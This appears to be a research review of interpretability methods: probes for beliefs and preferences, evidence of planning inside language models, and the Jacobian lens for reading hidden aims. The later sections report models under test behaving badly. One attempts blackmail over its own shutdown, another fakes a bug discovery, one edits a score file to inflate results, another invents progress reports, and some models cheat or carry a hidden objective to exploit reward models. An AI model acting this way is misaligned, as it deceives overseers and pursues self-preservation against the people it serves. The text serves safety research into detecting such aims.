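Each test text described two people with six propositions. The researchers wrote the texts from templates, had another model rewrite them as short stories, and then had the stories translated into Spanish. They trained the probes only on the template texts. The table compares the probes with questioning the model, Tulu-2-13b, directly. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the method's list and the true list, divided by the number in either. If a method lists six propositions and gets one wrong, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

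| Text | All six right: probes | All six right: questions | Overlap: probes | Overlap: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The last row matters most for safety. The instruction ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes, so the model still represented the text correctly while answering falsely. In another test, Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The overlap fell to zero for its answers but was still 0.68 for the probes. These results are encouraging, but neither test gave the model a reason to disguise its internal representation of the text.

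The experiment's world was also very small. Each category had between 14 and 60 members, and countries appeared only as places where people lived, so the probes never had to identify the relation and could not have told "lives in" from "fled from". The method also cannot output a negation, so "Greg does not live in Italy" might well produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy). With three people in a text, the similarity scores no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

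### Towards ordinary text

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends this work to longer texts. It reports that the binding subspace shifts position between contexts but keeps its overall structure when researchers shuffle the text or remove parts of it. A monitor that corrected for the shift might therefore be able to follow the bindings.

A safety monitor would have to tell "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one proposed kind of monitor could detect such differences. The monitor would read the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the residual stream made up of directions that each make the model more likely to say a particular word.

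The test sentences were about harmless pairs, such as a doctor and a nurse. A probe reading the full activation at the end of a sentence could tell who had acted on whom 98% to 99% of the time in three models. A probe reading only the workspace was right 57% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and one reading a random part of the activation of the same size did slightly better. The models had represented the roles, but a monitor that read only the workspace would have mostly missed them. However, disabling the workspace's most active directions made one model worse at tracking roles, so the workspace seems to matter for binding in some models.

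Reading the full activation doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs of characters and tested it on a third, its accuracy at the character's own token was only 59% to 64%. At the end of the sentence, the probe did worse than guessing, which they attribute to the design of the test. These results fit Zhang and McCoy's finding that "actor" as subject and "actor" as object can be separate features, since a probe that learns some of these features may not recognise others. A general monitor for deception would need to work for characters and actions missing from its training data.

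### Why truth is easier to label than desire

Even a perfect list of the propositions a model represents would not show which ones it believes and which it wants to be true. To train a probe for an attitude, researchers need correctly labelled examples. They can get labels for truth by checking simple facts. For example, they can confirm that China is bigger than the Vatican, give the sentence to a model and label the activation "true". This label describes the world rather than the model's belief, but for simple facts the two usually agree. Researchers can't look up a model's goals in the same way. To label "the patient recovers" as a goal, they would already have to know that the model has this goal.

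Chalmers notes that theories of representation usually appeal to the information a state carries or to how the system uses that state. Beliefs fit the information approach fairly well, because they should vary with the facts. On a classic principle about desires, a system wants an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. A probe measures the information in an activation, but this principle concerns what the system does across many situations.

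Even truth has been hard to pin down. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, review probes that learned to separate true from false statements but failed on sentences containing "not". One explanation is that models use two directions, one for truth in general and another that flips when a statement is negated. In a simplified version, the activations would be:

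| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements might add the two numbers, which gives 2 for truths and −2 for falsehoods. On negated statements it would get 0 every time. Training on both kinds of statement would lead it to use only the first number.

A probe that passes this test may still be detecting something other than belief. Experts accept most statements labelled "true", so the probe could be tracking expert opinion. Friedman and Duede also distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs should change with the evidence, while acceptance can change with what is at stake, so they think researchers would have to vary both the evidence and the stakes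 and watch how the system behaves. It is similarly unclear whether propositional probes detect belief, because a model can represent that Greg lives in Italy while treating Greg as a character in a story.

### Reading preferences from choices

Since nobody can look up a model's desires, researchers have used its choices instead. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly offered two models a choice between two tasks. From the choices, they gave each task a utility, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to pick. They then trained a probe to predict the utility from the activation x at the end of the task's description:

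predicted utility = w · x + b

On held-out tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The direction w also affected Gemma's choices. When the researchers added w to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the chance that Gemma picked the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered that chance to about 1%.

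The probe seems to measure more than the topic of a task. Under Gemma's usual persona, the probe scored harmful tasks well below harmless ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher. A comparison probe, which read the same conversations through a separate text-encoding model, did not reverse its ranking.

This is probably the best evidence so far that researchers can read a preference from activations, but the method is far from a goal detector. The same direction separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. The models may prefer saying true things, or the direction may represent a general kind of approval. Either way, an inspector could not tell from a high score alone whether the model believed a statement or wanted it to be true.

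The labels also came from behaviour, so if a model hid a goal by always choosing innocent tasks, the probe would learn the false preferences those choices showed. Preferences between tasks reveal little about what a model would pursue over a month of work. The scores depend on the persona, so Gilg and colleagues warn that a probe trained under one persona may mislead a safety team when the model adopts another.

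Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by giving a model its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a particular square on a grid. Probes recovered a rough map with the agent's position and the target. This shows that the agent represented where the target was, but an agent told to avoid that square would also need to represent it. According to the paper, there is still no established way to attribute goals to such systems.

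### A running record of thoughts

Chalmers proposes combining all these readings in a thought log, a record of a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. An inspector could see both what the system did and what it was trying to achieve. A fuller version would link each entry to the earlier entries that led to it and to the mechanism that produced it.

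A system that reads a model's whole thoughts and tells its beliefs from its goals would need several things that don't exist yet. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that researchers didn't expect, but they can't reliably show how those concepts combine. Binding probes can combine concepts, but only from lists that researchers prepared. The system would also have to identify the model's attitude to each proposition, and Chalmers would like a theory of which computational facts make a state a belief or a goal. Current theories are incomplete, and he expects the project to take decades. Models' written reasoning and the descriptions that verbalisers produce are already in sentences, but either can misstate what the model is computing.

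The log would also need a rule for what to leave out. A system that believes the virus harms the patient arguably also believes endlessly many things that follow from it, such as "the virus harms the patient or it is raining." Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, ranking attitudes by importance, or letting people search for particular ones. A search could find a stored but inactive belief if someone knew what to look for.

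### More than one set of beliefs and goals

Philosophers studied a version of this task long before anyone tried it on a neural network. In radical interpretation, an interpreter has to work out what a person believes, wants and means, starting with no knowledge of any of it. Donald Davidson, who named the project in 1973, allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. A year later, David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person, but he did not think anyone could really do the task, because nobody could gather those facts. Researchers can record nearly all of an AI system's computation, so Chalmers thinks interpreting one has become a practical task.

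Behaviour alone can leave beliefs and desires badly tangled. Suppose a medical system must choose between two drugs, and that the outcome it wants is worth 1 to it and the other outcome 0. Here are two interpretations:

| Interpretation | Chance that A cures | Chance that B cures | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the patient to recover | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
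| It wants the patient to die | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Both interpretations predict that the system will choose drug A. Adding more drugs to the choice would not distinguish them, because one can always reverse the goal and the probabilities together. But if a reliable truth probe showed that the system expects drug A to cure the patient, the second interpretation would fail. Detecting beliefs could therefore be a way to find goals. The inspector would also need to know whether the system believes it is being watched, since a system that wants to poison the patient might choose the right drug to avoid being caught.

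Davidson and others added constraints, such as assuming that the person is largely rational. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that these may not be enough. If having a belief just means that the belief is part of the best overall interpretation, several incompatible interpretations could be equally good. The contents of a thought log would then depend partly on choices made by whoever built the logger. The paper concludes that defenders of thought logging must either reject this view of belief or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

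The objection is weaker against theories that tie beliefs to particular internal states, though nobody has a complete theory of that kind. It may also matter less for safety than for philosophy. If two interpretations fit every fact about a system, including what it would do in every possible situation, they predict the same behavior, so an inspector can use either. The doctor and the poisoner would act differently in some situations, so an inspector with enough evidence could tell them apart, but inspectors usually have only part of that evidence.

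Some philosophers would judge what a model believes or wants by its behaviour. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that facts about belief depend on actual and potential behaviour and on conscious experience, rather than on deep internal architecture. Friedman and Duede similarly want researchers to start from behaviour across many contexts, and doubt that even perfect access to a model's internals would settle what it desires. This is good advice for an honest model, but testers of a deceptive one would still want evidence from its internals because, as Hubinger worries, there are situations they cannot stage.

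### Are propositions the right units?

Critics also doubt that a network's computation naturally divides into propositions. One network might store the fact that the virus harms the patient, and work out "the virus harms the patient or it is raining" only when asked. Another might store the longer statement directly. A description of their circuits would show this difference, but a log of beliefs could be the same for both networks, even though they might behave differently in a new situation.

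Chalmers replies with his broad notion of a generalised attitude, the same one that covers thermostats. The content of such an attitude need not resemble a sentence. Chalmers would count a mouse's internal map of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate without containing any statements. The terms "belief" and "desire" can also help people explain and predict what the network does even if it isn't built out of beliefs and desires. He accepts that an account of the algorithm may often predict behaviour better, but thinks it may be too complicated for people to follow and may not explain why the system acted.

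This is a reasonable answer to the objection that networks do not think in sentences, but it makes the log harder to write. Some entries might be maps or probabilities for many possibilities, and Chalmers suggests that people may need new notation for contents that ordinary sentences can't express. Broadening the categories also does not help an inspector decide which beliefs and goals a particular system has.

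## Have plans been found inside models?

Researchers have found plans inside AI models, but these plans reach only a few words or moves ahead. Some language models choose the last word of a line of verse before writing the line, and researchers can get a different line by changing that word inside the model. Other studies have found similar planning in models that write computer code and in networks that play games.

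### What counts as finding a plan?

A model's future output can be predictable without being planned, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of the coming numbers from the model's activations, but the model can keep adding two without a plan.

To show that a model has planned, researchers need evidence of three things:

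- The model represents a future step, such as a word it will write later.
- It forms this representation before it acts on it.
- Altering the representation changes the future step and also the steps leading up to it.

The last condition is the most demanding. A model reading "The capital of Texas" might already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas". If researchers removed that representation, the model might no longer say "Austin", but it would still write "is" first, because "is" fits any capital. The model has retrieved the answer early without planning towards it. In contrast, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where the right choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun it has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen call the effect on the later word forward planning and the effect on the words before it backward planning, and they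 require both.

### How circuit tracing works

A feature log might show that "rabbit" was active at the end of a line of verse, but not what that activity led to. The method introduced in *Circuit Tracing* is an attempt to find out. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. It works in five steps:

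1. Researchers train a transcoder, the relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. Its features can therefore stand in for a computation, whereas an autoencoder's features only describe a state. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They build a replacement model for one particular prompt. The features take the place of the MLPs, an error term supplies whatever the features miss, and the attention patterns come from the original model's run.
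3. They calculate how much each active feature directly raises or lowers each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up. If "Texas" has a strength of 4, and each unit of it adds 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", its contribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2.
4. They draw the result as an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the arrows are contributions. They then remove the minor ones and group features with similar meanings.
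5. The graph describes the replacement model, so they test it on the real one by suppressing or adding features and checking whether the effects match.

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skipped "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, it named other state capitals. It answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with California ones.

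Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method's graphs also treat attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back to the line break, before the second line had begun, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". They had expected the model to improvise instead, writing freely until the last word and then picking one that both rhymed and made sense.

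Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed the whole line to "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains a comparison. In the graph for the word "like", that word depended on features for comparisons, which depended on the same "rabbit" features at the line break. The planned ending had shaped the sentence that led to it, so this case meets all three conditions.

The researchers also suppressed both endings and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. They tried this at each token, and the ending changed only when they did it at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. A couplet that began with a silver moon normally ended in "night". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit"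 it described "the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the sample lines ended in "hare", which suggests the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as well as the word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning ahead, or it may have planned a word for which the transcoder had no feature. Because feature dictionaries have such gaps, an inspector who finds no plan can't easily tell whether the model made one.

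### From "the coming fight" to "the morning light"

Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains a neater example in a newer Claude model. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a tool that assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the activations. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, before the model had written any of it, the lens showed "fight". The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight."

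The researchers then replaced "fight" with "light". They measured how strongly the activation pointed along the direction for each word, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, amounts of 5 for "fight" and 1 for "light" would become 1 and 5. The ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".

Both words rhyme with "night", so the swap kept the same rhyme and changed only which rhyming word the model was heading for. The model then used a different adjective to fit it. This rules out the explanation that the intervention altered the model's memory of the first line, which is hard to exclude in other rhyming experiments.

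The couplet is only one example, however. The same paper also tested swaps on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on one model and 70% on two others. The tool therefore often works, but these questions involve no planning, so the results don't measure how often models plan.

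### When do models plan, and when do they improvise?

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's internals, so they have looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights. Some of their results conflict.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", and subtracted the result from the average for another, such as "-ight". They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activation at a single token while the model read a new first line. In nearly all the models, the second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as it had ended in the original one before the change.

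The words before the rhyme changed as well. After a first line that ended in "a bird's wing", the model Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check that the new wording led up to the new rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. It completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as it completed ordinary lines with the original one. In a second experiment, they steered 23 models towards a different noun while the models answered questions, and all of them adjusted their use of "a" and "an" before the noun. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

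In most of the models, however, the steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so the intervention may have changed the model's representation of which word to rhyme with. That would change the second line whether or not the model had planned it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared the last word of the first line with the line break that follows it. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break in many models, and did better in larger ones. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers replaced the activation at one position with the activation from a run whose first line ended in a different word, and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme.

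| Model | Rhyme switched after replacing the last word | Rhyme switched after replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information it held at the line break. The other models went back to the rhyme word itself as they wrote, although a probe could also find the rhyme at the line break in the larger ones. Probes alone would therefore have suggested that several models had a plan at the line break, even though the information there had almost no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is very large.

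Hanna and Ameisen's results for the Qwen-3 family are also mixed. They traced circuits in five models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. On sentences like the one about the accountant, the two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Some of the models that failed could work out that one dog remained when told that there were five and four had left, yet they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". When the researchers took cases where a model had failed and multiplied the features for the planned noun by five, the model chose "an" much more often.

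The same models planned much less in couplets, usually beginning the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Steering that sound early changed the final rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models, and also changed some of the words before it. But the new words made the new rhyme no more likely than the old words did. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, this is forward planning without clear backward planning.

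The two teams agree that steering changes both the rhyme and the wording, but disagree about how well the wording prepares for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested whether the steered line makes the new rhyme more likely by itself, while Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the rhyme and tested whether the new wording made it any more likely. The preparation may also be brief. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, the largest whose circuits they traced, Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that seem to set up a short phrase, such as "in the night". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the components carrying the rhyme mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Many open models probably keep the required sound available and start preparing for it in the last few words, which is less impressive than building a whole line around "rabbit".

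Planning also varies from task to task within one model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) devised a test for planning that can be applied to different kinds of text. A feature counts as part of a plan for a later word if it promotes that word and if suppressing it early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word. If suppressing the feature has an effect only immediately before the later word, the model counts as improvising.

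Researchers gave the first line of the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which is much smaller than the models that planned most clearly. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymes, but no feature passed the test. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so a good rhyme is poor evidence that a model planned it.

The researchers then ran the test on 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the other 36 fitted neither category. Some were unclear because the later word already appeared in the prompt, or because suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense. One of the clearer cases was a task to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The model wrote the list's name and a comma, which left room for an instruction to sort by item 1, which is the second element because Python counts from 0. Features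 for "1" were already active at the comma, eight tokens before the number. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, the "1" never appeared, and the program failed its test.

A model's plans can also be wrong. An earlier version of the same model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it was planning to use both the right formula and a wrong one. Suppressing the features for the wrong formula produced the right answer.

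### Plans on a board

Nobody can say which plan for a couplet is correct, so a reading of a model's plan is hard to check against anything except the line that follows. Plans in board games are easier to check, because the rules determine what a sequence of moves would achieve. If a probe indicates that a chess network has predicted a certain reply, an observer can check whether that reply is legal and whether it is the best one.

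Nainani and colleagues describe two studies of this kind. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues trained probes on the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero and recovered the best moves up to three ply (single turns) ahead, which covers the program's move, its opponent's reply and the program's next move. Chess programs have long looked ahead by running a search that their programmers wrote, but this network had learned to look ahead. Ma and Rui count the study as evidence about the network's mechanism.

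In the other study, published in 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and pushing boxes in the wrong order can make the puzzle impossible. The researchers found patterns in the agent's activations that encoded the sequence of box moves needed for a solution. This is closer to an ordinary plan than a rhyme is, because it has several steps whose order matters. Before the agent made any of these moves, an inspector could check on paper whether they solve the puzzle.

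These methods depend heavily on the games, though. The researchers knew the squares, the pieces and the legal moves, and they decided in advance how far ahead their probes would look. An agent that can write any program or send any message has no short list of possible moves.

### Finding variables and finding algorithms

Nanda divides interpretability methods into those that find variables and those that find algorithms. A variable is something the model tracks, such as the word "rabbit" or the position of a box. An algorithm is the procedure that computes and uses the variable. A feature dictionary is a list of variables, and an attribution graph is an attempt to recover part of an algorithm.

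This distinction is why the rhyming results go beyond feature lists. Nothing in the "rabbit" feature marks it as a plan. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected fires on the word "green" in all sorts of text, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen also found that features for planned words appear to represent just those words, whether or not the model is planning. If a log showed "rabbit" at the end of a line about a carrot, the model could just as well have been thinking of an animal that eats carrots as planning a rhyme.

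The feature was a plan because it raised the probability of "like" immediately and of "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers learned this only by following the arrows in the graph and changing the feature.

The swap from "fight" to "light" falls between the two kinds of result. It identifies a variable and proves that later computation depends on it, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at "fight" or which components turned "fight" into "coming". Other studies have identified some of the components in open models. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that just five attention heads, the units that move information between positions, carried the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing what those five carried switched the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the entire activation at the best single layer. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two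 heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets.

These are small pieces of an algorithm, and they may not carry over to other tasks. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B used different components when it planned the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan separately for each common task, without developing a single mechanism for all of them. If they are right, an inspector who had fully explained how a model plans rhymes would still have to study how it plans for other tasks.

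### How far ahead do the plans reach?

The rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets came an average of eight tokens after the line break, and the number in the sorting program came eight tokens after the comma. Eight tokens is less than 0.01% of the 100,000 that an agent might produce while working on a task for several hours.

The plans that matter most for safety would also differ in structure from a planned rhyme. To plan a rhyme, a model only has to choose the last word of the line, and it can work out the rest as it writes. A plan to copy a file once the supervisor has logged off has steps that must happen in order and depend on a condition, and it might have no visible effect until that condition is met. None of the language-model experiments looked for a plan like that.

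Tracing such a plan would be harder even with better tools. With a couplet, researchers know to start from the last word and work backwards, but a hidden aim may influence many small choices without any single word revealing it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a broader action instead, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the action, and there has been little work on this so far.

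Some evidence suggests that models don't plan very far ahead when they reason in writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its reasoning, across 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times. The probes did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy rose above 90%. On easier questions, the probes could roughly predict the answer early on, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern-matching.

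This is weaker evidence against long plans than it may seem, because the probes tested for the answer, the length of the reasoning and the next few words, and could have missed a representation of the method. A person who decides to count the digits one by one has a plan but doesn't know the answer until the end. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also reports that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, which makes it risky to generalise from counting or verse.

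Some experiments also hint at longer plans. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged a model towards a wrong answer and the model then wrote reasoning that justified it. The reasoning can run much longer than a line of verse, and the answer seems to have shaped it from the start. But the wrong answer came from the prompt, so it is hard to tell whether the model had a plan of its own or was responding to the nudge.

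The short horizon may partly reflect which models researchers were able to study. Planning increased with size in most of these experiments, and the open models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Training may also matter. During ordinary pretraining, a model always sees the correct earlier words, even when it would have chosen badly, so failing to plan does little harm to its later predictions. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own earlier choices. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such models face more pressure to plan, and developers train many of the agents that carry out long tasks this way. An agent can also write a long plan in its notes and reread it later, instead of holding it in its activations the whole time.

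## Can internal states be put into words well enough to expose hidden aims?

Tools that put activations into words have sometimes exposed aims and suspicions that models did not mention. But researchers had planted most of those aims, and the tools miss a lot and sometimes add false details.

A safety inspector rarely knows in advance what a hidden aim would be about. The newer tools output whatever they detect in an activation as a list of words or as ordinary sentences.

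### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, which revealed the planned word "fight" in Claude's couplet, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final,t′ be the activation after the last layer at the same position or a later one, t′. A small change to the first produces a change in the second. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t records how strongly each number in the later activation responds to each number in the earlier one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

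J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

They compute this once for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and treat the result as if it had come out of the last layer:

readout = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W_U is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The inspector reads the most probable tokens.

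The averaging distinguishes directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word from those that do so only in a particular prompt. Suppose pushing an activation in direction A raises the score for "virus" by 3, 2 and 1 in three prompts, while direction B raises it by 6 in the first prompt and lowers it by 3 in the other two. Someone who studied only the first prompt would choose B as the direction for "virus". The averages are 2 for A and 0 for B, so the lens associates the word with A.

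An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly, as if every layer used the same coordinates. In earlier layers it gives mostly meaningless words. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the work, attributes most of the measured improvement to counting words the model might say later as well as the next one. His group built the newer lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts.

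### What the lens showed in alignment tests

In a blackmail test like the one Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that the executive who was going to shut it down that day was having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

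A transcript of this good behaviour would not show how much the model had noticed. But the word "leverage" doesn't show that the model considered using the affair, since an honest assistant could also recognise that the emails would give someone leverage.

The lens was more informative when the model's behaviour was puzzling. Claude Opus 4.5 once searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. It left these out of its answer and reported invented progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the reports, which suggests that it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads. Someone with only the transcript might think the model was hiding bad news about its maker, and Nanda says he would not have thought of a prompt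 injection on a first reading.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 produced similar readings when the model misbehaved. After failing to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where it changed course and "fake" at the word "add". In another session, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "realistic" appeared as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The edits were also in the transcripts, so the words mainly help explain why the model made them.

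The researchers tested whether the lens could detect a bad disposition before it affected the output, using a model deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. Its makers first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, then let it learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, and finally gave it safety training that only partly worked. The researchers gave the model 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit-card numbers, and forced its answers to begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed "secretly", "trick", "fraud" and "deliberately" in this model, and "code" and "request" in a comparison model.

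These words were already common after the model had read the documents, before it had practiced cheating. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and safety training made them less common. Their presence therefore cannot distinguish a model that has learned to cheat from one that has only read about cheating. Nanda was not particularly impressed by this test, because he suspects broad misalignment of this kind is easy to detect.

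He was much more impressed by a test on a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues built in 2025. Its hidden objective is to get high scores from reward models, the automated judges that grade a model's answers during training, by exploiting their biases. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither in the model with the hidden objective.

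### Did the model behave well because it suspected a test?

If a model suspects that a blackmail scenario is staged, its refusal is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. The researchers collected words that indicate this suspicion, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and removed the directions for those words from Sonnet 4.5's activations. They then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

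| | Said it was a test | Attempted blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 71% | 0 of 180 |
| Test-related directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 |

Nanda suggests that removing these directions may only stop the model from writing words such as "test", and that leaving those words out of its reasoning could change what it does next. In that case, we would learn little from the experiment about any belief the model holds but doesn't state.

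The unmodified runs provide a rough check. In about 52 of them, the model did not say that the scenario was a test. If silence alone led to blackmail at the rate in the modified runs, about four of those 52 should have included an attempt. None did, and the chance of that would be about 2%:

(167/180)^52 ≈ 0.02

This suggests that the intervention did more than suppress a word, as Nanda also suspects. The estimate is crude because the runs share six prompts and those in which the model stays silent may differ in other ways. In most of the modified runs, Sonnet 4.5 still refused, often writing that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation. Its suspicion seems to have been only one cause of its good behaviour.

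### What a list of words leaves out

The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. It shows "prompt injection" as two words, which the reader has to combine, and it may miss a concept with no short name. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, and Nanda's group found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" tended to appear when the model read ambiguous sentences. Nanda suspects that other models have similar concepts that the lens cannot show because no single English token expresses them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by deriving a direction for each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation, but someone still has to supply the candidates.

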